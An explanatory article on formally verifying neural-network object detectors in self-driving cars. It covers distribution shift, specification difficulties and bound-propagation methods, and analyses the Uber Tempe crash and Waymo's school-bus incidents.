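# Formal verification of perception networks in autonomous driving under covariate shift and rare inputs

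## What a proof about a perception network says

A driverless car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its perception software uses neural networks to turn this data into a list of the vehicles, people, signs and obstacles nearby. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written requirement. It is attractive for perception because a car will meet more situations than anyone can test, and one proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Much of the difficulty with these proofs comes from having to specify which inputs they cover.

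### From sensor data to boxes

An object detector is a network that takes sensor data, usually a camera image, and returns boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) sorts detectors into two families. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series, generally divide the image into a grid and predict the probability of each class and the coordinates of a box for each cell. Two-stage detectors first pick out regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. They tend to be more accurate but slower than one-stage detectors.

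A predicted box almost never matches a human annotator's box exactly, so researchers measure how close the two are, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the left, shares 3,000 pixels with the true one out of a combined 5,000, for an IoU of 0.6. If the box is 20 pixels off, the IoU falls to a third. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the 10-pixel error counts as a correct detection and the 20-pixel error as a miss.

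Detectors often return several boxes for the same object. After the network runs, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident box, discards the boxes whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Even if the network correctly detects two people standing close together, their boxes may overlap so much that NMS deletes one as a duplicate. A proof about the network's raw output therefore does not automatically apply to the list of boxes that the rest of the car receives.

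Every later module depends on that list. *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li et al., 2025) uses the example of industrial driving software in which a prediction module forecasts how the detected road users will move, a planning module computes the car's path, and a control module turns that path into steering and braking. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the prediction module doesn't forecast her movement and the planning module leaves no room for her. Unless another sensor or a later frame restores her to the list, the car can drive at her even when every later module works as designed.

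### For every input in a set

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard form of the verification problem. A specification has two parts, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the question is whether the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition. With P for the set of inputs, Q for the output condition and f for the network:

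$$\forall x \in P:\ Q(f(x))$$

A proof about a perception network has the form "P implies Q", where P is a condition on the input image and Q is a condition on the network's output. In the most common version, local robustness, P is that the image lies within a small distance ε of one given image, and Q is that the output stays correct.

In *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) extend this to detectors. They distinguish misdetection (the detector misses a real object), misclassification (it misses the object or gives it the wrong class) and overdetection (it reports an object that is not there). To exclude misdetection, their Q requires at least as many predicted boxes as true ones and, for every true box, a predicted box whose IoU with it exceeds the threshold. The true boxes come from a single labelled image. Using them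 for all of P is reasonable only because a tiny change in the pixels cannot move a pedestrian or make her vanish, which is a large part of why small neighbourhoods are convenient.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a test only reports what a system did on chosen inputs, so a test campaign can cover only finitely many of the infinitely many possible densities of fog. They also cite an estimate that on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, it would take some 6.62 billion test kilometres to show an improvement. A proof covers every density in P without any driving, but it establishes nothing about an input just outside P, whereas a test drive at least takes its inputs from the real road.

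A verifier is a program that searches for a proof. It may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time with neither. It is sound if it never reports that an unsafe network is safe, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as excluding missed violations and completeness as excluding false alarms. Many verifiers use bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the network can take on P. If the ranges are too wide, a sound verifier may fail to prove something true.

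Of the two properties, only soundness is essential to a safety argument. The field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A small caveat applies even to sound methods, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while the network in the car computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues note that this difference can change the status of counterexamples very close to the boundary.

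Everything so far concerns a deterministic guarantee: Q holds for every member of P, without exception. A probabilistic guarantee instead bounds how often Q fails when the inputs, the perturbations or the network's weights follow a stated distribution. For inputs from a distribution D it has the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,Q(f(x))\,] \geq 1-\delta$$

where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out data into a bound for new data that resemble them, yields guarantees of this type. The distinction matters most when conditions change. A deterministic theorem contains no statement about how often any input occurs, so a change in the weather cannot make it false; it can only take the car outside P. A probabilistic guarantee has D written into it, and loses its footing once the inputs come from somewhere else.

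### Ways in which the road departs from the training data

Covariate shift means that the distribution p(x) of inputs x changes between training and use, while p(y|x), the distribution of the correct answer y given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

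The term "covariate shift" is often used for anything unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, write that perception networks fail in "long tail" scenarios whose inputs deviate from the training data, and call this covariate shift. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together common enough to matter. Some of these, such as a person crossing an unlit road in thick fog, are examples of covariate shift, but others are not.

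During a city marathon, a street has far more people on foot than usual. Runners look the same as they do on any other day, so p(x|y) has not changed, but the class frequencies p(y) have. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this label shift. By Bayes' rule, label shift usually changes p(y|x) too wherever an image is ambiguous. For example, a distant upright blur is more likely to be a person on marathon day than on an ordinary day.

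Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the distribution of correct labels for a given image. It would occur if annotators had always labeled police officers directing traffic as pedestrians, and the company then introduced a separate class for people directing traffic. The distribution of images, p(x), doesn't change, but the correct label for some of them does.

If a detector's classes are vehicles, people and signs, a sofa that has fallen off a lorry belongs to none of them, so the detector has no correct class to assign. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift. The vocabulary is not settled, and Hodge and colleagues illustrate *label* shift with the arrival of a new class, so it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.

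Each kind of change affects a proof that P implies Q differently. In the fog, Q is still the right condition, but the proof covers the foggy images only if they lie in P. With a good enough description of fog, an engineer could enlarge P to include them. The marathon changes only how often the car relies on P and Q, which does not affect a deterministic guarantee but may invalidate a probabilistic one. In the officer's case, the theorem is still true, but Q is now the wrong condition. The sofa seems to me the hardest case to repair, because Q has no clause for sofas and nobody can include in P an object they did not think of.

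### The specification problem

The requirement that anyone would want to prove is roughly "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the detector returns a box around the pedestrian". Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, examine a sentence much like it and find no formal meaning for either half. Any array of pixel values of the right size is technically an image; few such arrays make sense, and nobody can describe which. The output condition is no better off, because it depends on where the pedestrians are, and the pixels alone do not supply that formally. They write what remains as

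$$\forall x \in\ ?,\ \Phi?(f(x))$$

with question marks where the set and the property (their Φ, the Q used above) ought to stand. A formula that picked out exactly the images with pedestrians, and their positions, would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and whoever had it would not need the network.

Some networks don't have this problem. Girard-Satabin and colleagues contrast perception with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are quantities with a known meaning, such as the position of an intruding aircraft, so engineers can write safety properties as inequalities. Researchers have proved several of these properties for a neural-network version of the system.

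Many researchers doubt that perception tasks can be formally specified. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes the difficulty to the fact that a logical formula must refer to objects and predicates, and an array of pixels provides neither. Khlaaf and Ryan write in *Verification of the learned model*, part of the guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, that the specifications of perception systems are "not amenable to formalisation" as provable constraints.

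Researchers prove how a network behaves on sets of inputs they can define. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes that a proof would ideally cover all "reasonable" inputs, but that this set is hard to define even for handwritten digits. The paper therefore uses small neighbourhoods of test images. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that this helps much. They argue that the neighbourhoods are arbitrary and that, since nobody can list all future inputs, it is unclear what safety claim such a proof supports.

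In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the gap on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Even the two most similar images in each class differed in at least one pixel by clearly more than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Neighbourhoods around all the training images covered 0% of the test images. Coverage is unlikely to be better for road scenes, which vary far more than digits do. Enlarging the neighbourhood does not help because, as Ghalan and colleagues observe, one large enough to hold a night-time version of an image also holds images that no camera can form.

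There are other candidates for P. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose the set of all images a simulator can generate, because the simulator's settings record where each pedestrian stands. How well the proof applies to real driving then depends on how closely the simulator matches the world. Geng and colleagues define P by the network's own neurons, as all inputs that switch a chosen set of them on and another set off. For the digit 1, they proved that no input with this pattern receives another label, and the pattern covered 959 of 1,135 test images of that digit (84%). This shows that the network labels such inputs consistently, but not that the labels are correct. For example, four test images of other digits matched the corresponding pattern for the digit 2. A similar proof for pedestrians would also not cover any pedestrian whose image fails to trigger the pattern.

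Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object, instead of writing an exact specification for the detector. This requirement is easy to state, but proving it takes a model of the environment, and they concede that for city traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables such a model needs.

### Three separate obstacles

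Defining the inputs is one obstacle that better software does not remove. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the description of real disturbances, not the solver, now limits formal methods in driving.

Computing the proof is another obstacle. Exact verification of common feed-forward networks is NP-hard, so the running time can increase very steeply as the network grows. Ghalan and colleagues therefore kept their steering networks small, between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons of the simple on-off type that verifiers handle best, though they remark that small networks are hard to train to expert quality. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Faster hardware and better algorithms help with this obstacle, but they don't correct a badly chosen P.

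The car must also check, while driving, that the current frame lies in the proved set. For a pixel neighbourhood this check is trivial, but the frame will nearly always fail it. For a set such as "fog up to a given density" the frame might pass, but the car must estimate the density from sensors that the fog degrades. Nor is it enough to check that the frame lies in the declared operating domain, the range of conditions for which the manufacturer claims safety. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Its domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the network may never have learned because too few training images showed them.

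Seshia and colleagues recommend identifying assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the car can monitor as it drives. Such monitoring can detect fog or darkness, but it cannot detect the police officer's new class from the camera feed. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) points out that a revised labelling rule may leave the distribution of images unchanged, in which case no test on unlabelled images can detect the revision.

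## Failures on the road: Tempe in 2018 and Waymo's school buses in 2025 and 2026

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself well inside its declared operating domain. Uber let these cars drive on routes it had mapped in advance, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain and snow. The road was dry and lit by street lamps that night, and Uber's fleet had already driven the route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published a timed reconstruction from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

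### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never labelled as one

The car was a modified Volvo SUV with a human operator in the driver's seat. It was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected a 49-year-old woman about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car hit her 5.6 seconds later.

Uber's software sorted every object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and from the object's tracking history, meaning its previously detected locations. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object in the class "other" got no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software dropped the tracking history and treated the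 object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
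| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assigned her the wrong goal, because vehicles and bicycles in the left lane normally travel along it. The software therefore alternated between predicting that she would stand still and that she would move parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

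The software then applied a braking rule as Uber had designed it. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. Avoiding the collision still required braking harder than the limit, so the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. It did not allow hard braking only to reduce the severity of an impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

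Even a correct classification might not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe. The software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

In the terms that Elboher and colleagues use for detectors, the Tempe failure was a misclassification, not a misdetection. The sensors detected the pedestrian, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time. A local robustness proof would have helped little, because there was no correct label to preserve. Such a proof also treats each input separately, and much of the failure came from the tracker discarding information between inputs.

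The NTSB points to the software's missing case for midblock crossings and to the general difficulty of classifying objects. It does not attribute the crash to covariate shift, although a person walking a bicycle across a dark road is presumably uncommon in training data. It adds that anyone testing in a city should anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally, and Uber covered them in operator training but not in the software's list of pedestrian goals.

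The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and would have had two to four seconds to react if she had been watching the road. The agency lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing causes. It also criticises the company for switching off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system drove. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's path with that braking switched on and with ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

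After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its class changes, added crossing midblock to a pedestrian's possible goals, and removed the one-second suppression. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber tested several changes together on a crash it already knew about, so the result cannot show which of them would have been enough.

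### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that were displaying their stop signals. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases from May to 11 November, according to *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In Austin, where Texas law requires drivers to stop for such buses and remain stopped, the school district documented 19 cases. In one of these, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody was hurt in any of these cases.

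The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) on 17 October 2025, after an incident in Georgia. According to NHTSA, the Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, passed close to students getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and then went past the stop arm on its other side.

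Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could treat a car already yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the road. The rule about priority vehicles and the requirement to wait for school buses are both reasonable, but the prediction triggered the first at the wrong moment and the planner let it override the second. The repaired software no longer prioritizes clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights.

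By Waymo's account, the cars detected the buses, so a proof that the detector never misses a school bus would not have fixed the defect. But this account doesn't fit all the reported cases. Waymo dates the first known event of this kind to 22 September 2025, while Atlanta reported cases going back to May, before the August release.

Waymo had installed the fix in every affected car by 17 November and believed that its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, though some may have occurred during the rollout, which began on 5 November. The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students. In *School Bus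 Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so. Waymo refused the district's request, according to the safety researcher Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating once its cars are proven to be breaking traffic law, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars.

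The fault was different in a later case in Austin, where Waymo's remote assistance gave a car a wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

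The software's first reaction was right here, but the human's answer was wrong. Asking for help when unsure is a common fallback, and Bayesian detectors are one way to decide when to ask, but the person who answers may also be wrong. "If there is a school bus with active signals, stay stopped" is about as clear as traffic requirements get, and one could imagine proving that a planner obeys it. The guarantee would hold only if the planner received correct information about the signals. On 12 January the answer from Michigan was false, so even a planner proven to obey the rule could have driven on. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also examining other incidents in Austin, including one on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

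On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. In its filing, NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo reported the remedy complete, but gives no count. NHTSA also intends to find what caused the later incidents, so the explanation in the recall report may cover only some of them.

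Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is some evidence of progress, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a citation requires someone to record the passing and the police to act on it, and school buses mostly stay parked over the summer. The statement also doesn't include how many stopped buses the cars met in those months.

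### Rare objects and unknown hazards

To measure how well detectors recognise unusual objects, researchers collect examples on purpose, because neither Tempe nor the school buses gives a clean measurement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built CODA, a set of 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects in each. Some belong to classes that driving datasets leave out, such as a runaway tyre, and others are strange examples of familiar classes, such as an overturned truck. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8% on CODA. Recall is the share of the real objects that a detector finds, here averaged over several IoU thresholds.

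The result is now dated and does not describe detectors since trained on far larger image collections. It also mixes two kinds of failure. The overturned truck is an example of covariate shift, while the tyre, like the sofa that fell off a lorry, is an example of semantic shift. Missing a tyre on the verge does no harm, so tests such as Fail2Drive put a complete driving system into unfamiliar simulated scenes to see what the car does.

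ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. The Tempe crash fits that description closely, since the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Known hazardous scenarios call for a redesign or a restriction. The "unknown unsafe" scenarios are harder to address because developers first have to find them.

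Under that scheme, the pedestrian in Tempe and the stopped school buses were known hazards that the software did not handle, although nobody knew how the August release would mishandle a stopped bus until the cars did it. Waymo issued recalls for other hazards in 2026. In May it recalled 3,791 systems because the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, 2026). In June it filed another recall over freeway construction zones, and it resumed freeway service on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). In November it filed two more, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

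Anyone could have listed floods and roadworks in advance, but people tend to list a case like the officer who vanishes halfway through an instruction only after it has happened.

### How far a fleet would have to drive

Driving more miles does turn unknown hazards into known ones, but slowly. Suppose that there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, that they occur independently, and that a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The chance that a given kind has not turned up after m miles is

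$$e^{-m/10{,}000{,}000}$$

After a million miles, the probability that a given kind of hazard is still unseen is e^(−0.1), or 0.905, so about 905 of the 1,000 kinds remain unseen. Together these occur about 905 times in 10 million miles, so a new kind appears about every 11,000 miles.

Suppose the company perfectly repairs each kind of hazard the first time a car meets it. At the start, the cars meet an unrepaired hazard every 10,000 miles. After a million miles and about 95 repairs, they meet one every 11,000 miles, a difference passengers would not notice.

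Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA figures quoted by NPR. In the example, 100 million miles reduces the expected number of unseen kinds to 0.05. But the example assumes that each kind occurs once in 10 million miles. If another 1,000 kinds each occur once in a billion miles, about 905 of them would still be unseen after the same mileage. A new one would then appear about every 1.1 million miles, or nearly two a week for a fleet of that size. No one can tell in advance from mileage how many such kinds there are or how dangerous they are.

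A clean record has limits that are just as easy to calculate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash list 37 crashes and incidents, and in none of them did a car strike a pedestrian. Its cars had driven one loop roughly 50,000 times, or about half a million miles. By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. If each trip around the loop counts as an independent trial, the bound is 3 in 50,000, so this record could not rule out the software hitting a pedestrian as often as once every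 17,000 loops.

For deaths, the required distance is much larger. A fleet would need to drive about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 662 million kilometres, the motorway figure that Ghalan and colleagues cite. At 2 million miles a week, that would take almost twelve years. One fatal accident along the way would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to more than 3 billion kilometres.

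The calculation also assumes that all the trials test the same system. Waymo's features for priority vehicles had been in its cars for some time, but according to the company the bad behaviour appeared only with the August release. The 100 million miles before that release were driven with different software. A developer can often reasonably argue that most of the old evidence still counts because most of the code did not change. But that argument depends on engineering judgment about what a change can affect, and that judgment was wrong here.

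Averages can also hide such a defect, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall while repeatedly making the same mistake in front of schoolchildren. Waymo claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. The school-bus cases do not contradict this, since they caused no injuries and would not appear in those statistics.

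## Proving small detectors robust to pixel changes

Verifiers handle local robustness better than any other property. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, and Elboher and colleagues extended this verification from networks that only label an image to small networks that also draw a box around an object. Both groups rely on bound propagation.

### Ranges through a two-neuron network

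Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x, which may lie anywhere from −2 to 2, and two such neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.25$$

Suppose the network must report a pedestrian, which it does when y > 0. It meets this requirement for every x. When x is below 0, both neurons output 0 and y is 0.25. Between 0 and 1, y rises with x, and above 1 the changes in the two neurons' outputs cancel, so y stays at 1.25. A network with millions of weights is too large to check by hand this way, so a verifier computes ranges of possible values instead.

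The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Since x lies between −2 and 2, x − 1 lies between −3 and 1. The first neuron's output is therefore between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1. The lowest y that these ranges allow is 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75, so the method fails to prove a true statement. This minimum combines h₁ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x to be 2. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, attribute the method's loose bounds to this failure to capture dependencies between variables.

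Linear relaxation keeps x in the formulas for longer. A neuron is unstable if its z can be negative or positive on the input set, because the verifier then doesn't know whether the neuron is on or off. If z runs from l to u, the neuron's output lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It also lies above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes α as a parameter that the verifier can optimise. Here h₂ is at most (x + 2)/4 and h₁ is at least αx, which gives

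$$y \;\geq\; \alpha x - \frac{x+2}{4} + 0.25 \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)x - 0.25$$

With α = 1/4, the x cancels and y is at least −0.25. This bound is tighter than −0.75 but still doesn't prove the property. The bound depends heavily on the slope α, since α = 0 gives −0.75 again and α = 1 gives −1.75, which is worse than plain intervals.

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If the second neuron is on, h₂ is exactly x − 1 and h₁ is at least x, so y is at least x − (x − 1) + 0.25 = 1.25. If it is off, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at least 0, so y is at least 0.25. The two cases cover every x, and y is positive in both, which proves the requirement.

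In a larger network, the verifier may have to split more neurons within a case it still can't verify. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that the search is complete once the verifier has split all the unstable neurons, since each neuron is then linear within its case. But n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30. The search ends early if the verifier finds a counterexample. If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown".

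A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes for control problems. Splitting input ranges doesn't suit images, because even a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 input values, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that splitting neurons is far more efficient when there are many inputs. Elboher and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which splits only when linear relaxation alone fails. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

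### From a box to a yes-or-no question

In both studies, the network predicts one box for one object, and the IoU between that box and the true one must stay above a threshold τ for every allowed change to the pixels. Bound propagation gives a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. Converting those ranges into a range for the IoU takes care, because IoU divides the area of the boxes' intersection by the area of their union, and both areas depend on the same coordinates.

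Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide and 10 high. The verifier has established that the predicted box has the same corner and the same height, and a width w between 8 and 12. The intersection then has an area between 80 and 100, and the predicted box has an area between 80 and 120. The union is the true area plus the predicted area minus the intersection. If the verifier treats each of these as a separate range, the union could be as large as 100 + 120 − 80 = 140, and the IoU could be as low as 80/140, or 0.571. (By the same reasoning it could be as high as 100/80, or 1.25, which no IoU can be.)

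The union of 140 combines a predicted box 12 wide with an intersection only 8 wide, and no single box has both. When two boxes share a corner and a height, the IoU is the smaller width divided by the larger one, as *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) works out for the one-dimensional case. The IoU is lowest at w = 8, where it equals 0.8. With τ = 0.6, this true minimum proves that the detection is safe, but the bound of 0.571 is too low to do so.

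Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA implemented both calculations, calling the first Vanilla_IoU and the second Optimal_IoU. Optimal_IoU works because the IoU never falls when one coordinate moves towards its true value, whatever the other three are. The worst box must therefore have every coordinate at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The result is exact for the four ranges but not necessarily for the network, since the network may never produce the worst combination of coordinates that the ranges allow.

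Elboher and colleagues avoid the division, which most verifiers don't support. If I is the area of the intersection and U the area of the union, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} > \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad I - \tau U > 0$$

They append layers to the network to compute I and U from the predicted coordinates and output z = I − τU. The verifier then only has to check whether z is positive for every input in the set, which is the kind of check it already does for ordinary classifiers.

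Removing the division doesn't by itself make the bound any tighter. In the example, separate ranges for I and U give a z of at least 80 − 0.6 × 140 = −4, which is again no proof. What helps is that z is now part of the network, so linear relaxation can trace it back to w. Since U = 100 + 10w − I, z equals 1.6I − 6w − 60. The intersection is 10w up to w = 10 and 100 beyond that, so between 8 and 12 it never drops below the straight line 40 + 5w. Substituting this line gives

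$$z \;\geq\; 1.6\,(40 + 5w) - 6w - 60 \;=\; 4 + 2w \;\geq\; 20$$

and the detection is proved safe without any splitting.

The condition that Elboher and colleagues call linear is linear in I and U but not in the network's output, because the areas of the intersection and the predicted box are each a width times a height, and both factors depend on that output. This problem did not arise in the example because the height was fixed. If width and height both range from 8 to 12, the verifier has to bound their product above and below with flat surfaces, and even the tightest ones only place the area of a 10 × 10 box between 96 and 104. Splitting every ReLU neuron does not remove that error. The paper's completeness proof assumes a verifier that is complete on the extended network, but the argument for plain ReLU networks no longer guarantees this.

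With exactly one true box and one predicted box, misdetection and overdetection become the same query: whether z stays positive. Misclassification needs two queries, one for the box and one for the class. The algorithm gives each a time limit and doubles the limit until it has an answer. It reports "safe" only if both queries are safe, and "unsafe" as soon as either is unsafe. To save time, it first runs a quick attack that searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation, and leaves the slow splitting for last. Images with several objects would also require a model of NMS, which both groups leave to future work.

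### What the two groups proved

Cohen and colleagues tested two small convolutional networks, each on 40 images. One network locates a handwritten digit on a black background of 90 × 90 pixels, and the other locates a runway in synthetic aerial images of 256 × 256 pixels. They allowed every pixel to change independently by up to ε and counted the boxes whose IoU provably stayed at 0.5 or more.

On the runway images, linear relaxation for the network with separate ranges for the areas in the IoU certified 25% of the boxes at ε = 0.0004, 2.8% at 0.0006 and none at 0.0008. The exact IoU calculation raised these shares to 97.2%, 75% and 27.8%. The network and images were the same, so the whole difference comes from the method of bounding the IoU. The method of bounding the earlier layers also mattered, since plain intervals for the network certified no boxes.

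These values of ε are very small. On the usual scale, where black is 0 and white is 1, neighbouring shades in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039. Cohen and colleagues certified every box on the digits at ε = 0.0002 but only 7.7% at 0.0006. If their images use that scale, 0.0002 is about a twentieth of the difference between neighbouring shades. The certified set then contains infinitely many arrays of real numbers but only one 8-bit image, the original, which could have been checked by running the network once. The comparison is less strict for resized images, because averaging neighbouring pixels produces values between the shades.

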